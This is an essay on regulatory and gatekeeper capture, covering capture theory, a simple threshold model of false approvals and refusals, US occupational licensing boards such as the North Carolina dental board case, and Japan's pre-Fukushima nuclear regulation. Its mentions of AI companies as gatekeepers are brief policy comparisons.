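# Gatekeeper Capture in Institutions That Control Access to Dangerous Capabilities

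## What a gatekeeper is and how capture is recognised

A gatekeeper is an institution that controls access to something dangerous. Examples include boards that license doctors, agencies that approve drugs and nuclear reactors, offices that classify government secrets, committees that review experiments on dangerous viruses and, more recently, the companies and officials who decide who may use the strongest AI models. Gatekeeper capture is a lasting shift in such an institution's decisions away from the public interest and toward a narrower one.

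The idea of capture comes from the study of American economic regulation. Since the 1950s, scholars have asked why commissions meant to restrain railroads, truckers and airlines so often seemed to protect them. In those industries, a captured regulator mostly cost people money. A gatekeeper that controls a dangerous capability can fail the public by giving access to the wrong people or by denying it to the right ones, and the theory needs some adjustment to cover both failures.

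### Terms

A *gatekeeper* is a public or private institution with the power to grant or refuse access to a capability that could do serious harm. A driving test office is a familiar example, because cars can kill people and learners may not drive alone until they pass its test.

*False approval* means granting access when the public's costs and benefits called for refusal, as when a driving examiner passes a candidate who cannot read a road sign. *False refusal* means refusing access when those costs and benefits called for approval, as when the examiner fails a home-care nurse who drives safely and then cannot reach patients. *Selective access* means deciding by the applicant's relationship to the gatekeeper (customer, rival, ally) instead of by risk. For example, an examiner might pass pupils from a friend's driving school and fail equally good pupils from another school.

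*Capture* is a lasting shift of a gatekeeper's decisions away from the public interest and toward a narrower interest, including the gatekeeper's own. The test centre would be captured if its managers hoped for later jobs at the largest local driving school and, year after year, passed that school's pupils despite faults that would fail anyone else.

Whether a decision is a false approval or a false refusal depends on the facts the examiner could have had at the time, not on what happens later. A driver who deserved to pass may still crash. False approvals are easier to notice than false refusals. When a bad driver passes and then crashes, there is a wreck and perhaps an identifiable victim. When a nurse who deserved to pass is failed, patients wait longer, and probably nobody traces the delay back to the test centre.

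### From Bernstein to Carpenter and Moss

In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railroad president to leave the young Interstate Commerce Commission alone. Olney wrote that the older such a commission got, the more inclined it would be to take "the business and railroad view of things", and that it would meanwhile satisfy the popular demand for supervision. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as evidence of capture. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, point out that it records only what one observer with a stake in the outcome expected to happen.

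Marver Bernstein, a political scientist at Princeton, turned that expectation into a theory in 1955. In his theory, a regulatory commission passes through the four life stages of gestation, youth, maturity and old age. Public anger produces a law, and a new agency enforces it with some zeal. Then attention moves elsewhere, and the agency loses its vigour and settles into an accommodation with the firms it oversees. The judge and legal scholar Richard Posner (2014), in *The Concept of Regulatory Capture*, finds the metaphor misleading because a body ages without anyone attacking it, whereas Bernstein was describing firms that overpower their regulator.

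Forty years earlier, Posner (1974), in *Theories of Economic Regulation*, had questioned the life-cycle view. Posner asked why an industry strong enough to control an agency could not prevent its creation, and why customers, who also care about the outcome, never capture the agency. He also asked which industry captures a commission that oversees railroads, truckers and barge lines at once. Posner then described how an agency could decline without being captured. Legislators create the agency while a problem holds their interest, but other problems arise and they no longer have time to supervise it.

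In *The Regulatory Process* (1961), Bernstein suggested that agencies protecting health and safety might be a special case. He observed that the public interest, as these agencies see it, tends to converge with the firms' business interest, since no firm wants to build an unsafe reactor or sell an unsafe vaccine. This is partly right, but an agency that sees safety the same way the firms do also has less reason to check their work.

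George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, dropped the assumption that agencies start out free of industry influence. In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), he argued that as a rule "regulation is acquired by the industry" and designed from the start to benefit it. Firms want to use the state's power to coerce, which they lack themselves, to obtain subsidies, fixed prices, restrictions on substitute products, or barriers to newcomers. Stigler expected established firms to prefer barriers to cash, because a subsidy attracts new entrants who then claim a share of it. For example, when Stigler wrote, the Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed US airlines, had not allowed a single new trunk line since its creation in 1938. Voters tolerate such arrangements because each loses too little to study the matter, while the industry gains enough to reward political parties with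 votes and resources.

Stigler's evidence did not fully support his thesis. The better of his two statistical analyses concerned the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. (Stigler conceded that the other, on occupational licensing, was "not robust".) Limits were tighter where railroads carried freight over short distances, and so competed with trucks, and looser where many farmers owned trucks. This pattern suggests that railroads and farmers influenced the limits, but Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, give an innocent explanation that fits equally well. Thinly populated states have longer rail hauls and fewer people for a heavy truck to endanger, so a legislature that cared only about safety might have set the same limits. They add that the United States deregulated airlines and trucking within about a decade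 of Stigler's article, which fits poorly with a theory that industries control their own regulation.

Sam Peltzman, who formalised Stigler's theory in 1976, now defends a milder version. *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (Conversable Economist blog, 2022) describes his view that a rule can improve health or safety on balance and still favour large firms, which can more easily afford the fixed costs of compliance. The US banking reforms of 2010 were meant to make banks safer, but their costs led many small banks to leave the business. Among gatekeepers of dangerous capabilities, this mix of public benefit and advantage to large firms is probably more common than pure capture.

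In these accounts officials have few interests of their own. William Niskanen, an economist at the Institute for Defense Analyses, had already built a theory around officials' interests. *The Peculiar Economics of Bureaucracy* (Niskanen, 1968) assumes that officials maximise their bureau's total budget, because salary, perquisites, reputation, power and patronage all rise with it. A bureau offers its funders a whole programme for a whole budget, which they can only accept or reject, so it can push output past the point where more work is worth its cost. In Niskanen's worked example, a competitive industry produces 100 units and leaves consumers a surplus of 5,000, while a bureau with the same demand and costs produces about 167 units and leaves them no surplus.

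A gatekeeper's output consists of reviews, inspections and permits, so the budget-maximising theory predicts too much reviewing. Whether the gatekeeper approves too many applications or too few depends on how it is funded. An agency funded by applicants' fees has a reason to keep applicants coming, while one whose funding rises after accidents has a reason to emphasise danger. The empirical evidence for budget-maximising is mixed, according to The Monkey Cage's *The Synergy of Practice and Theory* (2013). Niskanen later allowed for officials who care more about income and perquisites than the budget, and for zealots for their bureau's work. Posner noted in 1974 that agencies compete for appropriations every year and that a reputation for thrift helps them.

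Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, both at Harvard, tried to treat capture as a matter of degree instead of a yes-or-no question. They call capture weak when special interests reduce the good that regulation does but leave the public better off than it would be with no regulation, and strong when the public would do better to abolish the scheme or start again. Suppose a licensing scheme brings benefits worth 100 and costs 60 to run and comply with, for a net gain of 40. Capture that destroys 25 of that value is weak because a gain of 15 remains, while capture that destroys 50 is strong because it leaves a loss of 10. Carpenter and Moss suspect that weak capture is nearly everywhere and strong capture is rare.

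The word "weak" can mislead, though, because it describes how much benefit remains for the public, not how much influence the industry has. Carpenter and Moss accept that a regulator could serve the industry's interests entirely and still count as weakly captured. This matters most for the most dangerous capabilities. If open access would be catastrophic, almost any gatekeeper is better than none, so even very heavy capture can count as weak.

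Carpenter and Moss also add *corrosive capture*, in which firms bring about weaker rules, laxer enforcement or lighter penalties. Bernstein and Stigler worried about regulators who shut competitors out. Carpenter and Moss think that for several decades industries have wanted less regulation more often than they have wanted more, and that most plausible cases of capture are now corrosive.

### Who gains from the drift

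Most of this literature is about capture that benefits the overseen industry. Niskanen's work suggests that the gatekeeper itself may also benefit, by gaining income, influence or freedom from blame. Capture can also benefit the legislators, ministers and political appointees who can fund the gatekeeper, overrule it or dismiss its head.

People easily mistake political influence for industry influence. After the 2010 Gulf of Mexico oil spill, commentators across the political spectrum called the Minerals Management Service, the US regulator of offshore drilling, a captured agency. Research by Christopher Carrigan, summarised in Moss and Carpenter's *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, found that special interests did press the agency, but so did voters and elected legislators, who had given it aims that were hard to reconcile. An institution has a *dual mandate* when it must both promote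 and restrict the same activity. Sanford Gordon and Catherine Hafer found that political appointees measurably affected what another regulator, the Mine Safety and Health Administration, did, beyond the industry's influence.

Posner's 2014 essay would exclude some of these cases. Posner reserves the word "capture" for cases where firms fight their regulator and win, and treats regulation that lawmakers always intended to serve the firms as a separate category. An agency that carries out such a law is only obeying it, so replacing the agency's staff will not fix the law. The wider definition includes these cases because the public loses either way, but anyone who uses it has to say who gained.

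Knowing who benefits from capture does not establish whether the gatekeeper will be too lenient or too strict. Established companies may want easy approval for their own products and long delays for a newcomer's. Politicians may want quick approvals before an election and strict review after an accident.

### A model with numbers

Suppose an applicant is harmful with probability *p*. Safe access brings the public a benefit B = 1, harmful access brings a harm H = 9, and refusal brings nothing. Approval is then worth (1 − *p*) × 1 − *p* × 9, or 1 − 10*p*, which is positive when *p* is below 0.10. A gatekeeper that served the public perfectly would approve every applicant whose risk is under 10% and refuse the rest.

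Most gatekeepers feel only part of these consequences. Let *c* be the share of the benefit for which the gatekeeper gets credit, *b* the share of the harm for which it takes blame, and *g* anything it gains by refusing this particular applicant. It approves when *c*(1 − *p*) − 9*bp* is greater than *g*, that is, when

*p* < (*c* − *g*) / (*c* + 9*b*).

| What the gatekeeper feels | Approves when *p* is below | Resulting error |
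|---|---|---|
| All the benefit and all the harm | 0.10 | None |
| A fifth of the benefit, all the harm | about 0.02 | False refusals between 0.02 and 0.10 |
| All the benefit, a quarter of the harm | about 0.31 | False approvals between 0.10 and 0.31 |
| All of both, plus 0.5 for refusing a rival | 0.05 for the rival, 0.10 for others | False refusals of the rival between 0.05 and 0.10 |

The public loses a lot from these errors. Approving a hundred applicants who each carry a 5% risk would bring, on average, 95 units of benefit and 45 of harm. The gatekeeper that mostly fears blame rejects them all, so the public misses out on a net benefit of 50 units. Approving a hundred applicants who each carry a 20% risk would bring, on average, 80 units of benefit and 180 of harm. The gatekeeper that escapes most of the blame approves them all, which leaves the public 100 units worse off.

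In this model, indifference alone does not move the threshold. An official who feels half the benefit and half the harm still sets it at 0.10. The threshold moves when credit and blame are out of proportion, or when the official gains by refusing, and neither requires a bribe or a sense of wrongdoing.

The model leaves out a good deal. Real gatekeepers do not know *p*, they can attach conditions to an approval, and some harms are so large that no one can put a sensible number on H. Still, it shows how three quite different pressures can be expressed as thresholds that an outsider could in principle compare.

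### Why a bad decision is not proof

Suppose a gatekeeper refuses an applicant whose risk outsiders put at 7%. By the figures above, this is a false refusal. Fear of blame or a wish to hurt a rival could explain it. But a faithful gatekeeper might have read the same file and put the risk at 12%. Another might believe that the harm would be 19 rather than 9, in which case the right threshold is 5% and the refusal is correct. A single decision is not enough to show which explanation is right. A disaster after an approval is even weaker evidence of capture, because at a risk of 5% one sound approval in twenty ends in harm.

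Carpenter and Moss therefore expect anyone who alleges capture to set out a definite account of the public interest, show that policy moved away from it and toward the special interest, and show that the special interest intended this shift and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused a good part of it. Evidence of a motive is not enough, and neither is evidence that somebody profited, since almost any rule makes somebody richer.

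Some famous cases of alleged capture have failed this test. In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission declined to widen the band of frequencies open to broadcasters, and later writers treated the decision as a classic favour to the stations already on the air. David Moss and Jonathan Decker re-examined the record and found essentially no evidence of such a favour. Moss and Carpenter report that every major group, from listeners to manufacturers, had supported the decision. In *Mechanisms of Regulatory Capture*, Heims and Moxon (2023) tested similar charges about the painkiller Vioxx and found only limited capture through the revolving door (the movement of staff between a gatekeeper and those it oversees), information overload or a shared outlook.

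People who allege capture have interests of their own. *Regulatory Capture's Self-Serving Application*, a study of rulemaking at the US Food and Drug Administration, found that interest groups tended to call a rule captured when they did not get what they wanted from it.

The standard is strict, and Carpenter and Moss admit that it will miss some real capture. They regard airline licensing under the Civil Aeronautics Board as the American case that comes closest to meeting it, but even there they call proof of intent and action elusive. Intent is hardest to show for what the legal scholar James Kwak calls cultural capture, in which regulators absorb an industry's view of the world and sincerely believe that they are serving the public. Carpenter and Moss still require that the firms set out to shape that view for their own benefit. The standard seems too strict for deciding what needs fixing,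 since the public bears the same loss whether or not anyone planned it, but it is sound for deciding what an accuser may claim.

The test needs more care when applied to a gatekeeper's own interest. Carpenter and Moss wrote it with industries in mind, though they allow that the captor can be another group, such as a labour union. An agency can grow timid through thousands of small choices that no one meant as self-protection. A charge of self-serving capture therefore needs evidence, such as memos, testimony or budget papers, that officials weighed the agency's standing or income against the public's needs and chose the agency. Without such evidence, it is safer to call the change "drift".

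Recognising capture requires a definition of the public interest, and people disagree about what that is. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) asked experts in 17 interviews what the regulation of general-purpose AI should achieve, and the answers contained 14 different goals. Preventing harm came up in 15 of the interviews, but the goals also included innovation, privacy, competitiveness and community empowerment, and some of these conflict. A critic can fairly object that people who call a gatekeeper captured then mean little more than that it decided against their priorities.

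Carpenter and Moss require a "defeasible" account of the public interest, one definite enough for evidence or argument to overturn. Some people would measure that interest by what democratic majorities repeatedly choose, others by the sums of welfare economics, and Carpenter and Moss take neither side. In the model above, giving a defeasible account means stating B and H openly. If a critic then argues that H is 19, everyone can see that a threshold of 5%, which looked like capture when H was 9, would be exactly right if H were 19.

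So some verdicts will still depend on values, and a reader who rejects those values may reject the verdict. Verdicts about selective access depend less on values than verdicts about the other errors, because no value of H justifies refusing a rival at a 7% risk while approving a customer at the same risk for the same use. The gatekeeper can still reply that the rival is riskier, but that is a claim about *p*, which outsiders can check if they can see both applications.

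## Occupational licensing boards run by the licensed

American dentists need a licence from a state board made up mostly of other dentists. About one employed adult in five holds an occupational licence, including doctors, funeral directors and hairdressers, and practising members of the occupation usually fill most seats on the board that issues it. These members decide whether to admit people who may compete with them and whether to discipline their colleagues.

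### How a board works

A licensing board begins with a practice act, a state law that defines an occupation, sets the terms of entry and bars people without a licence from doing the work. Practitioners usually ask for the law themselves. Rebecca Allensworth, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, said on Freakonomics Radio that practitioners, often backed by their professional association, take a proposal to the legislature and gain control of the board once the law passes. Board members keep their ordinary jobs and spend a few days a year judging applicants, writing rules and hearing complaints. They can reject applicants over missing training or a criminal record, and they can restrict, suspend or revoke the licence of someone already practising.

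Governors appoint most board members, but some must choose from names that a professional association supplies, according to Pacific Legal Foundation's *Choosing the Gatekeepers* (2022). The foundation campaigns against licensing, but statutes confirm this point. Under the North Carolina General Assembly's *Session Law 2026-16* (2026), the governor fills the professional seats on the physical therapy board from a list that the therapists' association compiles. North Carolina's dentists elect six of the eight members of the State Board of Dental Examiners, hygienists elect a seventh, and the governor appoints only the eighth, a consumer.

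### The teeth-whitening case

That dental board lost the leading US case on self-regulation, *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. Federal Trade Commission* (2015). The Supreme Court's opinion, reproduced on FindLaw, sets out the facts. Dentists in the state began whitening teeth in the 1990s. By 2003 non-dentists were offering the service for less, some of them from kiosks in shopping malls. Dentists complained to the board, mostly about the low prices and seldom about harm to customers. The board put a dentist in charge of an investigation, and neither the hygienist nor the consumer member took part. Eight of the ten people who sat on the board in this period earned substantial fees from whitening.

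North Carolina's Dental Practice Act did not mention teeth whitening. Starting in 2006, the state's dental board sent at least 47 letters on official letterhead telling non-dentist whiteners and their suppliers to stop, often warning that unlicensed dentistry is a crime. It also advised mall operators to consider expelling whitening kiosks. The non-dentists left the market. The board could instead have proposed a rule that whitening counts as dentistry, which a state commission would have reviewed, or sued the whiteners, which would have left the decision to a judge.

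In 2010 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, charged the board with unfairly excluding competitors. The board relied on *Parker v. Brown* (1943), in which the Supreme Court held that federal antitrust law does not apply to a state acting as a sovereign. Later rulings extended this immunity to private parties if the state had clearly expressed a policy of displacing competition and state officials actively supervised how they carried it out. The board argued that it needed no supervision because it was itself a state agency.

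The Court disagreed by six votes to three. Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote that if a "controlling number" of a board's decision-makers are active in the market they regulate, the board has immunity only under active state supervision. The state need not manage the board's daily work, but its supervisor must review the substance of a decision, not just the procedure, must have the power to veto or change it, and must actually decide whether to use that power. The supervisor may not be active in the same market. In this case, an official with the power to cancel the letters and no stake in dentistry would have had to consider whether whitening was dentistry at all, but no official did so.

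Kennedy based the ruling on the risk that professional standards and private advantage will blend until the people involved cannot tell them apart, and he did not accuse the dentists of bad faith. AI companies run the same risk when they restrict uses in which they compete.

Justice Samuel Alito, writing for the three dissenters, thought the majority had mistaken a badly designed state agency for a private one. He thought it was enough that North Carolina's legislature had created the board and defined its powers. In *Parker*, the Court had granted immunity to a California scheme that benefited raisin growers and needed their approval to take effect, without asking who controlled it. Alito also doubted that anyone could apply the new rule, since it was unclear how many dentists make a controlling number or whether an orthodontist who never whitens teeth counts as a competitor. Technical professions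 need regulators who understand them, and a dental board without dentists would protect patients badly. Alito called counting practitioners a "rather crude test for capture" because an industry can capture an agency in many ways.

Membership alone is a crude test of capture, but the record against the dental board went well beyond its membership. The FTC found plenty of evidence that whitening by non-dentists is safe. The board's chief operations officer spoke of "going forth to do battle" with non-dentists, and the board used the one method that no outsider would review. This comes close to meeting Carpenter and Moss's strict test for capture. However, the finding concerns only one fairly safe service and doesn't address whether the board was right to stop untrained people from pulling teeth.

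### How common such boards are

*Foxes at the Henhouse* (Allensworth, 2017) examines how many state licensing boards resemble North Carolina's. Allensworth read the statutes behind all 1,790 boards and found that 1,515 of them, or 85%, are required by law to have a majority of members who hold one of the board's own licences. Some of these boards license several occupations, none of which has a majority alone. Excluding those leaves 1,239 boards, or 69% of the total. About 78% of all boards have explicit power to make rules.

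Allensworth also reviewed the minutes of more than 80 boards and found that professionals often had more control than the statutes gave them. Public seats stayed empty for years, and public members missed meetings. By law, New Jersey's court-reporting board has six seats and no professional majority, yet professionals were in the majority for every decision from 2014 on. Several times, the only two people present were professionals. South Carolina does not let the lay member of its dental board vote on licensing examinations. The minutes come from about 5% of boards, all of which publish them, so they cannot establish how common such practices are.

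### Strict entry and lenient discipline

Practitioners who hold a majority of a board's seats can favour themselves, but the majority alone does not show that they do. Allensworth followed boards in Tennessee for four years to see what they decided, and interviewed more than 180 people involved in regulating 28 professions. In *The Licensing Racket* (2025), Allensworth argues that boards shut out people who pose little danger and protect members who pose a great deal.

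As African-style hair braiding grew popular, cosmetology boards began regulating it, which reduced the number of licensed braiders and raised prices, according to Vanderbilt Law School's *Why Professional Licensing Doesn't Work*. One Tennessee braider accumulated thousands of dollars in fines. Licences for alcohol and drug abuse counselling were easy to get at first because therapists were scarce. The profession then pressed for higher standards until, according to Allensworth, a counsellor needed more hours of supervised practice than a physician.

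The boards handled discipline very differently. The first hearing Allensworth attended concerned a doctor who had traded drugs for sex with 11 patients. The board returned the doctor's licence and spent most of the hearing discussing how to require a chaperone without letting patients know that anything was wrong. Another doctor kept practising through two rounds of probation for drug offences and lost the licence only after a federal prison sentence and press coverage. When federal agents arrested about 30 Tennessee professionals for dealing opioids, the boards could have suspended their licences at once, but they met repeatedly without acting.

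Allensworth does not call this corruption. The members who restored the first doctor's licence had no personal connection to him, but most were physicians and saw someone who had started out much as they had. Boards also know little about the cases before them. They depend on complaints from patients, who often cannot judge their treatment and sometimes wanted the drugs. Licence fees pay for the investigators, and members prefer to keep their colleagues' fees low. Disciplined doctors then tend to lose the better jobs and move to patients with less choice. Allensworth found that 80% of the doctors working in Louisiana's prisons had a history of major discipline.

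In the previous section's model, a gain of 0.5 from refusing a rival cut the acceptable risk from 10% to 5%. If board members instead suffer a loss of 0.5 from removing a colleague, through sympathy or embarrassment, the risk they accept from the colleague rises to 15%. The board is then too strict with outsiders and too lenient with insiders, so telling it to be stricter or more lenient with everyone would correct one error and worsen the other.

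Most of this evidence comes from one state, as the Archbridge Institute's *Book Review The Licensing Racket* points out, and a set of shocking hearings does not show how often boards go wrong. Some leniency may be justified, since a doctor who has recovered from addiction can still treat patients well. But that argument is much weaker for a doctor who has abused patients, and it does not explain why the board wanted to keep patients uninformed.

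### What licensing costs and what it buys

Even a self-interested board might do more good than harm if licensing is valuable enough. Kleiner and Soltas (2022), in *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States*, estimated that value from differences between states. Opticians, for example, need a licence in Texas but not in Louisiana. They used a national labour survey to calculate the share of workers in each occupation and state who held a licence, then looked at what happened where that share was unusually high for both the occupation and the state. This method accounts for opticians earning more everywhere, or everyone earning more in Texas, but it assumes that nothing besides licensing sets Texan opticians apart.

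Going from no licensed workers to all licensed workers in an occupation raised average wages by 15% and hours per worker by 3%, and cut employment by 29%. Kleiner and Soltas infer welfare from these responses. They take the loss of workers as a sign that higher wages don't fully repay the required training, and estimate that the extra pay covers only about 60% of its cost. If customers have substitutes, they should spend more on the service in total when the gain in quality outweighs the rise in price. Multiplying the three figures above suggests that they spend about 16% less. Kleiner and Soltas estimate that the added quality is worth 80% of the price increase.

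Overall, licensing reduced the value that workers and customers got from the occupation by about 12%, and workers bore 70% of the loss. Workers still often ask for licensing, and those already practising can gain from it because the laws often exempt them from the new requirements. They can enjoy the higher wages while later entrants pay for the training.

These numbers apply only to occupations that some states license and others do not, which excludes medicine and law because every state licenses them. When Kleiner and Soltas extrapolated to universally licensed occupations, they found that licensing raised what customers would pay by 50%, enough to make it worthwhile. Their method also assumes that bad work harms no third parties and that customers do not underestimate its risks. Harm to third parties and underestimated risks are the main reasons for licensing dangerous work, so the 12%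 loss is not a sound estimate for it.

In the early twentieth century, most American women gave birth at home with a single attendant, a doctor or a midwife, so the attendant's skill mattered a great deal. Anderson, Brown and colleagues (2020), in *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health*, compared maternal deaths across states and years from 1900 to 1940, when 22 states and at least a dozen municipalities began to license midwives. Licensing reduced maternal deaths by 7–8%, or roughly 50 per 100,000 births, from a rate of about 700. To check whether hygiene had been improving in the same places, they looked at tetanus and at blood infections unrelated to childbirth, and found no sign that hygiene explained the result. *Long-Term Health Benefits of Occupational Licensing* (2023) links being born under a midwifery law to 2.5% lower cumulative mortality in later life.

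A rule can evidently save lives even when the people promoting it stand to gain. The doctors who campaigned for these laws competed with midwives, and some wanted to abolish midwifery altogether. They blamed midwives for fatal infections, although studies from the period found higher death rates among mothers attended by doctors than among those attended by trained midwives. In California, Washington and Wisconsin, the state medical examiners tested the midwives.

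The midwifery laws introduced standards where none had existed, and tightening existing standards may achieve much less. Modern midwife licensing can even open a market instead of restricting it. Kiser (2024) found that home births rose by 20–30% when states licensed midwives who were not nurses, with little evidence of any effect on the health of mothers or babies. All these studies compare places with and without a licence, and none compares boards run by practitioners with boards run by officials, so they cannot separate the effects of licensing from the effects of letting practitioners control it.

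### What states have changed since 2015

The 2015 ruling exposed boards to lawsuits but did not order any state to reorganise them. Within a year, FTC staff and California's attorney general had issued guidance on active supervision, and the California Board of Occupational Therapy's *Presentation by Legal Counsel* (2016) gave the board's members both documents. By 2017 Allensworth had counted more than a dozen antitrust suits against boards. In one of them, the telemedicine company Teladoc challenged a Texas rule that required doctors to meet patients in person before treating them remotely.

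North Carolina has changed little about who controls its dental board. A bill to respond to the ruling, *Amend Occupational Licensing Boards Statutes* (North Carolina General Assembly, 2016), died in the legislature. Ten years later, dentists still elected six of the board's eight members, according to *House Bill 1033* (Moran-Bates, 2026), a staff analysis for legislators. The bill it analyses would end the elections and let the governor, legislative leaders and the labour commissioner appoint an eleven-member board. A House committee approved the bill in May 2026 and sent it to the health committee, where it remained at the end of that month.

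The North Carolina General Assembly's bill *Dental Board Reform* (2026) would restrict licensing boards' warning letters more than dentists' control of the dental board. Every board in the state would have to tell recipients that its opinion is not a legal ruling and that only a court can order them to stop. A board would also have to adopt a formal rule to extend its definition of an occupation. These requirements would make another campaign against teeth whiteners difficult. But dentists would keep six of the dental board's eleven seats and control over the discipline of dentists, since only they could vote on granting, renewing or revoking a dentist's licence. The bill repeats the Court's point that state officials must actually exercise their power of review, but it does not name an official to review the board's decisions.

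In July 2026 the state did remove one of the board's powers, the required advance review of contracts between dental practices and the companies that manage their business affairs. Scalzo, Arnold and colleagues (2026) report in *North Carolina Removes Prior Review Requirement for Dental Management Agreements* that the board can still investigate these contracts after they are signed, and that several other states are moving towards more review of them.

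Changes elsewhere have also left practitioners with much of their control. A California law of October 2025 lets a second dental assistant take the seat on the state's dental board that had been reserved for a hygienist. The Cato Institute's *Case Against State Occupational Licensing Boards* still describes many boards as operating with little oversight, though Cato, a libertarian think tank, opposes most licensing. Allensworth would keep licensing for dangerous work that calls for professional judgement, but would either add outside members, expert staff and stricter procedures to the boards or hand their decisions to state officials.

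Some states have instead made it easier to bypass a local board. By 2026 twelve had joined a compact that will let dentists and hygienists licensed in one member state work in the others without a separate licence, according to *Where 2 interstate dental compacts stand in 2026* (Becker's Dental, 2026). A board in the compact loses some of its power to keep out dentists from other member states, but people who are not dentists gain nothing from it.

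## Japan's nuclear regulator before and after Fukushima

Civil servants oversaw Japan's nuclear reactors. Unlike the dentists on a licensing board, they had no practice of their own to protect, but their oversight still failed. On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami knocked out nearly all electric power at the Fukushima Daiichi plant. Nuclear fuel keeps giving off heat after a reactor shuts down, and without power the staff could not cool it. Three reactors melted down, and about 150,000 people left their homes. The plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), later pointed out that its safety measures had all passed government inspection.

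### Regulators inside the promoting ministry

The inspectors worked for the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), part of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), which also promoted nuclear power. A second body, the Nuclear Safety Commission, wrote safety guidelines and checked NISA's reviews. According to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a radiation incident aboard the nuclear-powered ship *Mutsu* led to an official review and then, in 1978, to new laws. These laws created the commission but left the licensing of power reactors with the ministry that promoted them. The United States had separated licensing from promotion a few years earlier.

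The utilities also knew more about reactors than the officials did. *Lessons From Fukushima* (Lukner and Sakaki, 2013) compares the four main Japanese inquiries into the accident. One inquiry found that the utilities had far more money and technical skill than the regulators, and that a civil service of generalists struggled to build expertise. It also found that nobody had clearly divided the work between NISA and the Nuclear Safety Commission, so neither was clearly responsible for a gap.

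### How the parliamentary commission got its evidence

The harshest of the four inquiries came from the Diet, Japan's parliament. Opposition parties pushed for it because they distrusted the cabinet's investigation. The Liberal Democratic Party, which had governed for most of the nuclear era, feared the new government would use that investigation to blame its predecessors. The Diet's ten commissioners, under the physician Kiyoshi Kurokawa, worked for six months and published *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (NAIIC, 2012). Its Japanese preface lists almost fifty years of one-party Liberal Democratic rule among the causes.

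NAIIC interviewed 1,167 people for more than 900 hours and questioned 38 witnesses at public meetings. According to NAIIC's full Japanese report, it made over 2,000 requests for documents and used its legal right to demand them for 13 items. NISA had failed to answer several requests for papers about power loss, and NAIIC obtained those papers only by invoking this right. NAIIC could also have asked the Diet to use parliament's stronger investigative powers, but never needed to.

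### Power loss, earthquakes and tsunamis

Those papers concerned station blackout, the loss of all alternating-current power at a plant. Under a 1990 guideline, plants did not have to plan for a long blackout, and a working group of the Nuclear Safety Commission was considering whether to revise it. The Japan Times' *watchdog let utilities justify omitting nuclear plant power supply safety steps* (2012) reports that in October 1992 the commission's secretariat asked the utilities to "write a composition" on why nobody needed to prepare for blackouts of more than 30 minutes. TEPCO replied that properly run plants were safe enough and cited the reliability of their emergency power. The working group put TEPCO's text into its report, and the commission required no new measures. Haruki Madarame, who chaired the commission at the time of the accident, apologised for letting power companies help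 draft the guideline.

NAIIC's English summary attributes this episode to NISA, which did not exist until 2001, but its Japanese digest correctly names the Nuclear Safety Commission. Ignorance does not explain the episode, because the officials were considering the right question when they asked the companies for reasons to support an answer the officials had already assumed. A stricter rule in 1993 might still not have saved the plant, because planners at the time did not expect the batteries to fail as well, and the flood at Fukushima disabled the batteries of three reactors.

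The earthquake reviews failed more slowly. The plant's first three reactors, which the government approved in the 1960s, were designed for shaking of at most 265 gal, about a quarter of the acceleration of gravity. The Nuclear Safety Commission tightened its guideline in 2006, and NISA told every operator to re-check its reactors. In 2008, TEPCO's interim report on one reactor raised the assumed shaking to 600 gal. NISA accepted this report although it covered only the reactor building and seven of the many important safety systems. The final reports were due in June 2009, but TEPCO moved its own deadline to January 2016 without asking. NISA knew the plant needed strengthening, but it called the work voluntary and allowed the delay. When the earthquake came, TEPCO had not reinforced any of the three oldest reactors, the ones that melted down.

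By 2006, NISA and TEPCO knew that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut all power, and that a wave higher than the Japan Society of Civil Engineers had estimated could disable the seawater pumps and damage the fuel. The utilities had been improperly involved in developing the society's method, according to NAIIC, and NISA adopted it without testing it. TEPCO contradicted itself by citing probability calculations that made a large tsunami look unlikely while arguing that such calculations were too uncertain to justify building defences. NISA did not order any defences. It published nothing about its discussions with TEPCO and kept no records of them, so no outside seismologist could object. In 2011 the water rose to about 14 metres above sea level around buildings that stood at 10 metres.

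TEPCO had reason to oppose new rules, which could have forced it to shut reactors for rebuilding and would have helped residents who were suing to close plants. The regulators had a similar motive. NISA and the commission had approved these reactors and assured the public that they were safe, so ordering a reactor to be strengthened would have amounted to admitting that the earlier approval was too lenient. NAIIC found that the regulators also wanted to avoid losing lawsuits over plants they had approved. Each past approval therefore gave them a reason not to require further improvements, even without industry lobbying.

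### Lobbying over radiation limits

The utilities' lobby, the Federation of Electric Power Companies, also tried to influence the science behind radiation limits. Most countries base their limits on the advice of the International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), a body of scientists. Sakiyama's *What was clarified by The National Diet of Japan Fukushima Nuclear Accident* quotes federation records that NAIIC obtained. According to one, the ICRP's 2007 recommendations had met all of the power companies' requests. Another records a hope that research would show that radiation risks do not accumulate, a finding that could lead to "substantial deregulation". For years the federation also paid, through another organisation, for Japanese ICRP members to attend meetings abroad.

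Hisako Sakiyama, a medical doctor, sat on NAIIC and published this account with an anti-nuclear group. The scientists reject the inference. Ohtsura Niwa, who sat on the ICRP's main committee, told AP (2012) that the industry had paid for flights and hotels but that the money had not influenced his science. The ICRP still held that the risk falls to zero only when exposure does, contrary to what the Japanese utilities had hoped. A lobby reporting to its own members also has reason to exaggerate its successes. The records prove that the utilities tried to loosen the standards, but they are weaker evidence that the utilities succeeded.

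### What NAIIC meant by capture

NAIIC's central finding is that the regulator and the regulated had switched positions, causing supervision of nuclear safety to collapse. The Japanese digest calls this a "reversed relationship" and uses *regulatory capture* to help explain it, defining the term in a footnote as a state in which regulators become the operators' captives and devote themselves to maximising the industry's profits. The English summary defines it more loosely, as a state in which oversight "effectively ceases".

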